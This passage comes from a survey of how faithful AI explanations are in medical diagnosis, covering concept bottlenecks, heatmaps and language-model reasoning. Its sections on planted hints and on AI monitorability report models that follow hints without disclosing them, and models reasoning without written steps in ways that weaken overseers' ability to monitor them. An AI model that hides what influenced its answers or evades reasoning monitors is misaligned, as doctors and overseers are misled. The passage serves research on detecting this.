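The final classifier can recover the activations exactly, since a₁ = (c₁ + 2c₂)/7 and a₂ = (3c₁ − c₂)/7. It can then do whatever the original network did. Calling c₁ "spiculation" and c₂ "irregular margin" would not change the accuracy. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that random concepts can allow exact recovery even when there are fewer concepts than activations, if the activations vary in only a limited number of ways.

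The test of the concepts themselves used artificial images of single objects with a known shape, colour and texture. It compared two final steps, a classifier trained on the model's concept scores and a fixed rule that treats each score as a measure of the concept it is named after. The fixed rule fails if the names are wrong. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
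|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP (matches images to text) | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO (detects named objects) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was almost always right, regardless of the quality of the concepts. Random mistakes in the labels did little harm because they averaged out, but systematic mistakes did not average out, such as when a labelling model marks a boat as present wherever there is water. Grounding DINO, which was trained on natural photographs, had trouble detecting simple shapes on a white background. Its 85% accuracy probably looks respectable because most concepts are absent from any one image, so a model that rarely detects anything is usually right.

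Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept faithful if its score matches the true concept, whereas the usual definition requires an explanation to describe what the model computed. By the usual definition, the last step of all five models is perfectly faithful, since a reader can see exactly how the scores lead to the answer. But the reader would misunderstand the scores, and Schmalwasser and colleagues stress that this can happen without leakage.

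These results count most against bottlenecks whose concept labels come from another dataset or model. A bottleneck like the knee model, trained on radiologists' labels for the same kind of scan, corresponds to the first row of the table. Even there, good diagnostic accuracy is no evidence that the concepts are sound, so developers need to test the concept scores separately. When nobody has labelled concepts on the hospital's own scans, Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to distinguish those scans from the images used to teach the concepts. If the classifier can easily tell them apart, the concepts are likely to transfer badly. In their artificial data, this measure had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the actual errors.

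Some researchers have responded by restricting the final classifier. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), one part of the network scores the image on each concept, and another does the same for the name of each class. The network predicts the class whose scores best match the image's on a few top concepts. It has no freely trained final layer that could undo a random mixture. After adaptation to each dataset, its accuracy was on average 3.94% lower than that of CLIP, the black-box model it builds on. However, both parts are trained partly to get the class right, so their scores could still come to share information that the concept names don't describe.

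Another response is to use fewer concepts. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large pool of unnamed patterns and keeps only those that help reproduce a black-box model's output. A person can check a few dozen names but not thousands. A small set also gives the final layer less information for rebuilding the original activations. Stammer and colleagues warn that a concept with a good name may still track a spurious correlation, so a domain expert has to review the list.

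### Built-in and post-hoc explanations compared

Few studies compare built-in and post-hoc explanations on the same medical images. *SMILE* (Yang, Schmatz and colleagues, 2026) does so with a select-then-predict network for patients who have several kinds of data, such as a CT scan and blood tests. The network picks the most informative parts of each and predicts from them. Its training resembles INVASE's but adds a term that limits how much information the selected parts retain about the full input.

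For the images, Yang and colleagues kept only the regions that an explanation marked as important and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A small drop suggests that the explanation included what the model needed. They also measured how much the explanation could change when the image changed slightly, and lower values are better on both measures.

| Dataset and measure | LIME | SHAP | SMILE |
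|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 CT, drop in probability (%) | 36.4 | 48.1 | 30.2 |
| Glaucoma images, drop in probability (%) | 12.0 | 15.1 | 9.2 |
| COVID-19 CT, change in explanation | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Glaucoma images, change in explanation | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

SMILE has the best figure in every row, but the methods did not explain the same model. LIME and SHAP explained L-MIB, a network with the same image encoders as SMILE but no built-in explainer. Yang and colleagues present this as a fair comparison because the explainer is the only difference, but that difference is important for this test because SMILE was trained to predict from selected patches and L-MIB from whole scans. When most patches are missing, part of L-MIB's drop may come from the unfamiliar input, as Hooker and colleagues found for ordinary photographs. Running LIME and SHAP on SMILE itself would have removed this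 advantage.

SMILE's drop on the CT scans is also surprisingly large. A network that uses only its selected patches should lose almost nothing when the others are removed. SMILE's training gives the patches graded weights instead of selecting or rejecting each one outright, so the unselected patches may still have some influence.

The test would not catch encoding either. If SMILE's selector passed on the diagnosis through its choice of patches, keeping those patches would preserve the code, and the drop would be small. The concern is real because INVASE's objective is a special case of SMILE's, and the main experiments include no check for encoding. On the CT dataset, SMILE was right for 92.4% of patients, compared with 80.3% for a version that received randomly chosen parts of the scan and the clinical data. The gain could come from better evidence or from a code. Yang and colleagues could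 find out by testing the version trained on random parts with the parts SMILE selects, since that version could not have learned the code.

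## Language models that write both an answer and an explanation

A language model such as ChatGPT can give a diagnosis and the reasons for it in a single reply. The reasons come in ordinary sentences, so a doctor doesn't have to interpret a heatmap or guess what a learned concept means. But the model's design doesn't ensure that the diagnosis depends on the reasons.

### One network, two orders

A language model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the network takes all the text so far as input and gives every possible next token a probability. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The same weights therefore generate both the answer and the explanation. For a case x, an explanation e and an answer a, the probability of the whole reply depends on which comes first:

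Explanation first: P(e | x) · P(a | x, e)

Answer first: P(a | x) · P(e | x, a)

When a language model writes its answer before its explanation e, the answer's probability doesn't depend on e, so the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. The answer can depend on e if the model writes the explanation first, but the network still has the original case x in its input and may rely on x alone.

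Suppose a model writes that haze in the lower right lung suggests an infection, then gives pneumonia a probability of 0.92. An experimenter replaces the sentence with "the lungs look clear". The diagnosis depended on the original sentence if the probability falls to 0.30, but not if it stays near 0.92.

Written reasoning can help a language model reach its answer, because the network has a fixed number of layers and can complete only a limited number of calculation steps before it produces each token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result as input at the next step, as a person does with long multiplication on paper. Researchers call reasoning that comes before the answer a chain of thought. Asking for one often improves performance on hard problems, though the network may not need it on easy ones.

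### Learning from human explanations

In 2018, Camburu and colleagues released e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with human-written explanations of why the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Networks trained on it learn to label a pair and write an explanation in the same style.

*Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (Majumder, Camburu and colleagues, 2022) describes RExC, a later network of this kind that explains before it answers. RExC first selects important words, such as "men" and "bicycle race". It uses them to retrieve background facts, for instance that a bicycle race requires bikes, and writes an explanation from the relevant facts. A final layer then predicts the label. Training combines a loss for the label with one for the explanation.

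On e-SNLI, RExC labelled 92.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 93.1% for the best model without explanations. Human judges gave an outright "yes" to 93.9% of its explanations and 94.1% of human-written ones. These ratings measure plausibility. The final layer receives the original sentences as well as the explanation, so it could predict the label without using the explanation. When Majumder and colleagues perturbed the model, they found a strong association between explanations and predictions, but they describe this only as a necessary condition for faithfulness.

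### Planting a hint

Researchers can test an explanation by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the hint appears in the explanation. For example, they ask a multiple-choice medical question, then ask it again with a line saying that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and an explanation that gives only medical reasons omits it. Yanda Chen and colleagues ran tests like this in 2025. When a model had used a hint, the hint appeared in the written reasoning 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

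Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, planted wrong hints in 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam:

| Model | Followed the wrong hint | Fall in accuracy (points) | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost never |

The explanations were usually unfaithful because they omitted the hint's influence. Following the hint was not itself unfaithful, since a user who states the answer may well know it. Suppose a referral letter mentions a suspected blood clot in the lung, and the model agrees because of the letter but cites only the patient's breathlessness. The doctor would mistake the model's agreement for independent support. Claude mentioned the hint far more often than the other models, but it followed wrong hints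 about as readily.

Less direct cues had little effect. Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three examples in which the correct answer was always B, then a question whose correct answer was not B. The models chose B only 1% to 2% of the time, although Turpin and colleagues had found in 2023 that answer positions could bias language models. No explanation mentioned the pattern, and a faithful explanation should not mention it if it had no effect.

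*Where does hint following and concealment arise* describes Dhoot's replication of earlier work, in which eleven models readily followed simple hints but wrote out the computation when using a hint took real computation. So the same model may omit one influence from its explanation and reveal another, depending on whether it needs the text to reach the answer.

### Editing the written reasoning

Researchers can also interrupt a model partway through its reasoning, change a step or delete the rest, and let it answer from the altered text. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. If the answer never changes, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. The result of inserting a mistake is harder to interpret, because the model still has the original question and may use it to correct the mistake. Companies often show users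 only a summary of the reasoning, so outsiders cannot always run this test.

### Removing what the explanation cites

Outsiders can always test a model's explanation by changing the question. Afolabi and colleagues asked the three models to support each step of their reasoning with an exact quotation from the question, then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

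They also report that removing quotations corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong, and take this as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. This evidence is weak because ChatGPT's correction rate is based on only the eight questions out of 100 that it did not answer correctly at first, and because its overall accuracy fell slightly when quotations were missing.

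The 10% figure has a problem too, because medical evidence is often redundant. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever a patient has at least two of fever, cough and a hazy lung. If a patient has all three, removing any one leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so the test would count all three as unused even though the model checked each one.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models and 150 questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and removing a concept from the question changed the answer in 23.3% of cases. The researchers separately had GPT-4o-mini, one of the six models, reword each question without changing its meaning. The table compares the two results.

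| Model | Accuracy | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 87% | 23% | 10% |
| MiniMax | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82% | 33% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 28% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM | 55% | 28% | 51% |

For half of the models, harmless rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept cited as a reason did. Some changes counted as evidence of faithfulness may therefore be ordinary instability. That would make 23.3% an overestimate of the share of cited concepts that mattered, while redundant evidence would make it an underestimate.

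Bolla and colleagues found that removals changed wrong answers more often than correct ones, with average scores of 0.398 and 0.212. They suggest that models can reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A more ordinary explanation is that correct answers tend to come from easy questions, where several findings support the same diagnosis, so losing one matters less. The score was also lower when a model gave the same answer more consistently over ten runs, which fits both explanations.

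The variation in the models' stated reasons may be the most worrying result for a doctor. Over the repeated runs, the models gave the same answer 73% to 96% of the time, but the lists of concepts they cited overlapped by only 3% to 14%. A doctor who asked twice could easily get the same diagnosis with different reasons. Different wording for the same concept may account for part of the low overlap.

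Other 2025 tests of language models on medical questions were also discouraging. Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in exam questions with "none of the other answers", and accuracy fell substantially for every model. A model that had reasoned its way to the diagnosis should have been able to reject the remaining options. The MedOmni-45° benchmark, which includes seven kinds of hint, measured accuracy, openness about the hint and resistance to misleading hints. Afolabi and colleagues report that no model tested on it balanced safety and performance well.

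Even so, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* concludes that written explanations help an observer predict a model's behaviour. An explanation can be informative about most related cases and still omit the hint that determined the model's answer in a particular case.

### Reasoning that never appears in the text

Written reasoning is most informative when a model cannot solve a problem without it, and models now need it less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release, partly to see whether overseers could catch harmful behaviour by reading what the models write. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

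One test uses mathematics problems and allows no written working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had got beyond problems of about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had previously expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028.

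Candidates taking the US medical licensing exam have about a minute and a half per question. A minute of mathematics isn't equivalent to a minute of medicine, but a model that can do so much work without writing it down probably doesn't need to write anything to answer most exam questions. Its explanation might still be accurate, but the question's difficulty would no longer be evidence of that.

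Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, link the ability to reason without written steps to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure progress in pretraining by perplexity, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without written steps. This trend is a problem for oversight because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. Some changes to the architecture also improved this kind of reasoning. A post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its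 data through the same layers several times. Looping would allow more steps of calculation before each token.

Models have also become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals. Recent models followed AISI's instructions to leave certain content out of their reasoning more often than earlier models did, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Because the instructions were explicit, the results don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and training on text from other models can both increase this control.

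*Monitoring Monitorability* found that a monitor with access to the chain of thought outperformed one with access only to the model's actions, and that longer reasoning was usually more informative. AISI also considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### Language models with a concept bottleneck

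A more reliable approach is to build the model so that its output depends on the explanation, as concept bottleneck models do for images. Early text versions only classified documents, and one relied on GPT-4 to label the concepts in every text, so its developers tested it on only 250 samples per dataset. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) did not need GPT-4, handled datasets of more than 500,000 texts and extended the design to models that generate text.

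Steerling-8B applies the idea to a general-purpose language model with eight billion weights. Its developer, Guide Labs, describes it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). One of the co-authors is Julius Adebayo, who had earlier tested heatmaps by randomising networks' weights. An ordinary language model computes a list of numbers, h, and multiplies it by a list of weights W for each possible token to get that token's score, or logit. Steerling-8B first splits h into parts that add up:

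logit = hᵀW = (named concepts)ᵀW + (unnamed part)ᵀW + (remainder)ᵀW

Suppose the logit for "pneumonia" is 4.0, with named concepts such as respiratory infection contributing 2.6, the unnamed part 0.9 and the remainder 0.5. These contributions add up exactly to the logit, so a reader can see that 65% of it came from named concepts. Developers can also suppress a concept and observe how the text changes.

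Guide Labs extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and trained a separate model to label over a trillion tokens with those concepts. Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked tokens, so it is trained on text with missing words. Deletion tests on it therefore largely avoid the problem that Hooker and colleagues found with such tests on photographs.

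By the company's own figures, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. As models grew, the penalty for including the concept layer stayed roughly constant, and the concepts matched their labels better.

Only the last step of such a model is open, because a black-box network still computes how strongly each concept is present. The concept labels come from another model, and Steerling-8B could learn that model's systematic mistakes, as happened with concept labels for images. The unnamed part may carry any information, like the extra channel that Havasi and colleagues added to concept bottleneck models. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design whose training removes information about the named concepts from such a channel. This helps a reader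 trust the names but does not make the channel readable.

The explanation also applies to tokens, while a doctor wants to know the reasons for a diagnosis. If Steerling-8B wrote a paragraph of reasoning and then "pneumonia", the decomposition would show which concepts raised the score of that word, but it would not by itself show whether the reasons in the paragraph had led to the diagnosis.

### Narrating another method's explanation

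Some medical systems use a language model only to describe another model's prediction. Kamalov (2026) tested this arrangement in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*. A neural network predicted whether patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Shapley values divided the prediction among six kinds of data, including cognitive tests and brain scans, and a language model turned the values into a report of up to 200 words for a doctor.

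Many patients never have the expensive tests. Kamalov therefore took 307 patients with complete records and hid their MRI scans, PET scans, spinal fluid results and genotypes in every combination. Kamalov tried five ways of handling the missing data, such as filling in average values, and the Shapley values often assigned credit to the missing tests. If cognitive tests received 0.20, the MRI scan 0.10 and a PET scan that the patient never had 0.05, this "phantom" share would be 0.05/0.35, or 14%. The average share was 12% to 23%, depending on the method, and it reached 28% to 45% when all four tests were missing.

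Kamalov treats any phantom share as unfaithful. By the usual definition, a phantom share can be faithful, because the predictor used the filled-in value. But a doctor who reads that the PET scan raised the risk will assume there was a scan.

The language models added errors of their own. When the prompt did not state which tests were missing, three open-weight models mentioned the gaps 48% of the time. Naming the missing tests raised this to 88% and cut the share of claims that cited a missing test as evidence from 2.1% to 0.1%. The models did much worse at judging whether a missing test would change the prediction, which matters when a doctor is deciding which test to order next. They were right only 27% to 41% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

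A program that checked these claims and sent wrong ones back for revision raised accuracy to 69% for the open-weight models and 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, the program checked each claim by restoring the hidden test result and rerunning the predictor, which is the same comparison used to measure accuracy. In effect, the models were told which answers were wrong before their final answers were scored. A hospital could not run this check for a patient who has never had the test, because it would have no result to restore.

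About 12% to 14% of the open-weight models' claims about whether a finding raised or lowered the risk contradicted the Shapley values or the patient's data. Checking did not help with these more basic errors, most of which the program missed. A larger phantom share made them more likely.

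## Whose error is it, the model's or the explainer's?

Some of the reports in Kamalov's dementia study cited test results that the predictor had never received. A doctor reading one could not have told whether the predictor, the Shapley values or the language model was responsible. A single network with a single heatmap raises the same question. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes two possible causes when an explanation differs greatly from what people expected. The explainer may have failed while the model was working properly, or it may have correctly exposed a bug in the model or its data, and one look at the heatmap is not enough to tell which.

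Deciding whether an error is the model's or the explainer's is the ownership problem, which Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls the "blame problem" in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. In practice, developers have to troubleshoot both the black box and the explainer, which *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) calls "double trouble".

The expert may also be wrong. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) write that an explanation succeeds only if the model predicts accurately, the explainer is faithful and the user understands the result. Suppose a heatmap looks wrong to a radiologist because it marks an area behind the heart where they see nothing unusual. If a CT scan later shows an infection there, the model and the explainer were both right.

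Rudin and Carlson accept that an explanation sometimes shows that a network misclassified an image because it relied on the wrong part. But this conclusion assumes that the explainer is right. ProPublica's linear imitation of COMPAS shows how that assumption can fail. The imitation depended on race, but Rudin and Carlson report that once analysts allow for the non-linear effect of age, machine learning finds no evidence that COMPAS itself does.

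### Two models with the same heatmap

Suppose two hospitals each use a neural network to detect pneumonia, along with a post-hoc explainer. Given the same chest X-ray, both networks output 0.90, and both heatmaps highlight the hospital's marker in the corner. The first network does rely on the marker, so its explainer is correct. The second relies on haze in the lung, so its explainer is wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
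|---|---|---|
| Relies on the marker | Yes | No |
| Explainer | Faithful | Faulty |
| Heatmap highlights | The marker | The marker |
| Output for the original film | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Output with the marker erased | 0.60 | 0.90 |

A radiologist sees the same number and the same picture in both hospitals, but only model A's prediction rests on bad evidence. Engineers should retrain model A on data in which the marker doesn't predict the disease. For model B, they should replace the explainer instead, since retraining the model could make a good network worse.

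The engineer can tell the two cases apart by erasing the marker and running the network again, as the last row shows. The test doesn't need an explainer, although the heatmap gave the engineer a reason to try it.

Neither result is quite conclusive. Model A's output may have fallen because a blanked-out patch is unfamiliar, so the engineer should also blank out an equally large patch elsewhere in the border. If the output stays at 0.90, the marker itself made the difference. Model B's output might have stayed at 0.90 because either the haze or the marker is enough to produce it, and the haze is still visible. To check this, the engineer can paste the marker onto a healthy patient's film and see whether the output rises.

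An explainer can be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as the choice of baseline. Integrated gradients with a black baseline can make a white marker stand out even if the network hardly responds to it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures to choices like this that researchers leave unstated, and argues that each failure comes from using a method to answer a question it was not designed for. The fault may then lie with whoever chose the baseline or misread the scores.

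### The same film in a self-explaining network

Now suppose the hospital uses a SENN with two concepts. For this film, "enlarged heart" contributes 0.4 and "opacity" contributes 1.8. The total is 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.90. These contributions cannot contain an explainer's error, because the software adds them up to make the prediction.

But a radiologist who sees no opacity on the film still can't be sure what the model's "opacity" concept means. People chose that name by looking at the images that score highest on the concept. If many of those images came from one hospital, the concept may respond to the hospital's marker as well as to haze.

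Erasing the marker helps here too. If the contribution of "opacity" drops to zero, the total falls to 0.4 and the probability to 0.60, as in model A. If the contribution stays at 1.8, the concept is responding to something else on the film, possibly an opacity that the radiologist missed.

In a self-explaining neural network (SENN), a concept's contribution is its score multiplied by a coefficient. For example, a contribution of 1.8 might be a score of 0.9 times a coefficient of 2.0. If erasing the hospital's marker from a film lowers the contribution, the score, the coefficient or both may have dropped. If the score dropped, the concept does not mean what its name suggests. If only the coefficient dropped, the concept may be sound, but the network gives it more weight on films from that hospital. A developer can see which number changed, but not why. In a concept bottleneck model with fixed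 final weights, the coefficient cannot change, but the marker can still affect the score through concept leakage.

With a self-explaining model, developers have one model to repair instead of two, but a doctor still can't tell from the screen alone whether "opacity" refers to the lung.

### What a poor test score proves

Even in tests on thousands of cases, an explainer may score poorly because of an error in the model. Akhavan Rahnama sorts these tests into five classes and argues that only the last class in the table avoids this problem.

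| Type of test | What counts as a bad result | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Deleting "important" features changes little, or a slight change to the input alters the explanation | The model responds erratically to altered inputs |
| Synthetic data | The explanation differs from the rule that generated the labels | The model learned a different rule |
| Model randomisation | The explanation stays the same after researchers randomise the model | The model kept some of its abilities |
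| Human judgement | People cannot predict the output, or would give different reasons | People know too little, or the model works differently |
| Interpretable models | The explanation differs from the model's known contributions | Nothing in the model |

In one robustness example, LIME marks a bird's body as important, but when researchers delete the body, the network still classifies the image as a bird. Akhavan Rahnama attributes the error to the network, because the edited image is unlike those it was trained on. But neither the network nor LIME may be wrong, since the background may be enough to identify the bird once its body is gone.

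The choice of replacement value can also distort the result. In tables of measurements, researchers often replace a deleted value with the average. If a patient's blood glucose is already average, the replacement changes nothing, so glucose appears not to matter for that patient, even if the model relies on it heavily.

It is just as hard to tell whether instability comes from the model or the explainer. If a film lies close to the boundary between two diagnoses, faint noise can change the model's output sharply, and a faithful explanation should then change too. Bove and colleagues add that methods such as LIME sample altered inputs at random, and that the cases users consider similar may not be the ones the model treats as similar. If the explainer is run twice on the same film, any difference between the two heatmaps must come from the explainer. Bove and colleagues would check faithfulness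 first, partly because developers can do this without involving users.

With synthetic data, researchers know the rule behind the labels, but the network may not have learned it. Suppose the label depends only on fever, and fever and cough nearly always occur together. A network could do well using cough alone. An explainer that correctly reported this would score poorly when judged against the rule.

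Akhavan Rahnama objects to randomisation tests because networks can extract real information even from corrupted labels. The objection is reasonable when part of the network remains intact, but weak when all the weights are random, because nothing the network learned is then left to explain.

Volunteers asked to predict a model's output from an explanation may rely instead on their own knowledge of the subject, or fail because they lack it. Comparing the explanation with an expert's reasons is a worse test, because it measures only how plausible the explanation is.

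The test can also be wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a language model trained to state what features inside a network respond to. Another language model graded its answers against reference descriptions. When people examined 100 answers that had scored zero, they attributed 43.5% to poor reference descriptions and 11% to errors by the grader. Only about 27% were clear errors by the explainer, and the rest concerned features that were active too rarely to describe easily.

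Interpretable models avoid the blame problem because researchers can read the right answer from the model. In a logistic regression, the log-odds are a weighted sum:

log[P/(1 − P)] = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each feature contributes wᵢxᵢ for a given patient, and the explainer should report approximately that value. Some earlier tests used the weights wᵢ alone as the correct answer, which would give every patient the same explanation.

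Success on such a model may not carry over to a deep network, and the result also depends on how researchers measure closeness. Different measures can favour different explanations, although Akhavan Rahnama's numerical example of this contains a mistake, and all three measures in it favour the same one. Suppose instead that the true contributions are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. An explanation of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.10 is numerically much closer than one of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.0, but only the second puts the features in the right order.

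### Looking for bugs with heatmaps

Another way to tell whether the model or the explainer is at fault is to introduce the fault yourself. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained networks with deliberate bugs and tested whether explanations revealed them. In one experiment, they trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs using photographs in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. Shown the backgrounds without animals, the network gave the matching label 97% of the time, so it had clearly learned to rely on the background.

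Most of the 15 methods that Adebayo and colleagues tried highlighted the background. The similarity between the methods' heatmaps and an ideal one that marked only the background was 0.44 to 0.70 for 13 methods and below 0.1 for the other two, where 1 means identical. Adebayo and colleagues emphasise a more lenient comparison, with scores of 0.78 to 0.98, but its standard includes each method's own heatmap of the empty background, so it partly compares a method with itself.

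Heatmaps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the training images. The heatmap for an image looked much the same whether the network had learned it with the right label or the wrong one, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. The explainers may not be at fault, because a network could rely on the same pixels of a bird in both cases and attach the wrong name to them.

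Heatmaps from different models can also look alike. Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient heatmaps that two networks produced for small pictures of clothing. One network had been trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The heatmaps had a visual similarity of 0.70, although the two networks' rankings of the pixels were almost uncorrelated. Someone looking at the heatmaps could easily have concluded that the networks worked alike.

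In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling software that identifies dog breeds. They saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. The median ratings for three kinds of heatmap were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the second model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

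Participants may have hesitated over the background model because they did not know whether to blame it or the heatmap, though the study did not test this. Anyone who knows dogs can at least see that a poodle is not a beagle. A radiologist would find the decision harder, because a new film usually comes with no confirmed diagnosis to compare with the model's.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The background in that experiment was easy to see. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied whether explanations help when nobody knows what to look for. Some of their networks estimated the developmental stage of a child's bones from hand X-rays. To create a shortcut, they added the hospital tag "MGH" to every training image of a child who had not reached puberty.

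They confirmed the shortcut by pasting the tag onto other films. They classed a network as relying on the tag if it then switched to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. They also trained normal networks, which switched less than 10% of the time for any of the shortcuts they tested. These two groups correspond to models A and B. The table shows how closely each method's heatmaps for films with the tag resembled an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag.

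| Method | Hand, relies on tag | Hand, ignores tag | Knee, relies on tag | Knee, ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they often highlighted it when the network ignored it too. For SmoothGrad on knee X-rays, the two scores were almost equal. On photographs of dogs, gradient heatmaps matched the tag slightly better for the network that ignored it (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). Model B's misleading heatmap is therefore realistic. *Feature salience* (2026) also found that attributions depended mainly on the structure of an image rather than on the relations between features and labels that the model had learned.

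An engineer who does not suspect the tag may look only at films without it. On such films, for three of the four methods, heatmaps from hand X-ray networks that relied on the tag were only weakly similar to those from networks that ignored it, with similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39. But an engineer with one network has no second set of heatmaps to compare. When the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a tag, the researchers had difficulty detecting it with any of the four methods, even when they knew about it.

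Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend various dog-breed models, and warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. Without a warning, the median rating for a model with a shortcut was 4 out of 5 when participants saw only predictions and 3 when they also saw any of three kinds of explanation. With a warning, the median was 2 for participants who used TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defines with examples. It was still 3 for those who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps.

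Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations were ineffective without a warning. This slightly understates the effect of SmoothGrad. Unwarned participants who saw its heatmaps gave the sound model a median rating of 4 and the flawed one a 3, so they were more cautious about the flawed model, though not enough to reject it.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticise the similarity measures. In a toy task, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 out of 1 for detecting a known shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues propose measuring whether a classifier can tell from an explanation if the model uses a shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks with it and 100 without, trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each.

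With heatmaps, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square in the corner, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better with explanations that listed the most influential training images, at 89%, 88% and 80% respectively. It often succeeded even on images that did not contain the shortcut, especially those from the class associated with it.

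So explanations can carry information about a shortcut that people fail to see. But a hospital cannot easily use this information, because training the classifier requires many networks with and without the shortcut, and somebody must already know what the shortcut is to build them. The results also come from simple shapes, which are much easier to work with than medical images.

### Testing explainers on models with known workings

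With logistic regression, we can tell whether an error is the model's or the explainer's, but the model may be too simple to show how an explainer handles a neural network. *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) instead uses Lei and colleagues' neural network for beer reviews, which selects some of the words in a review and predicts a rating from those words alone.

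A word that the network did not select can still influence the rating through encoding, so Camburu and colleagues fed the selected words from each review back into the network alone. If the network selected exactly the same words again, it would also make the same prediction, so the other words had contributed nothing. The researchers discarded every review that failed this check, including 72% of the aroma reviews.

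Each remaining review also had to contain at least one clearly relevant word, meaning one whose removal changed the predicted rating by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A sound explainer should rank such a word above every word that contributed nothing. The table shows how often each explainer failed to do this, and how often it ranked a word with no contribution first.

| Rating and error | LIME | SHAP | L2X |
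|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, irrelevant word first | 4.2% | 4.7% | 6.6% |
| Appearance, any such misranking | 24.4% | 16.8% | 28.9% |
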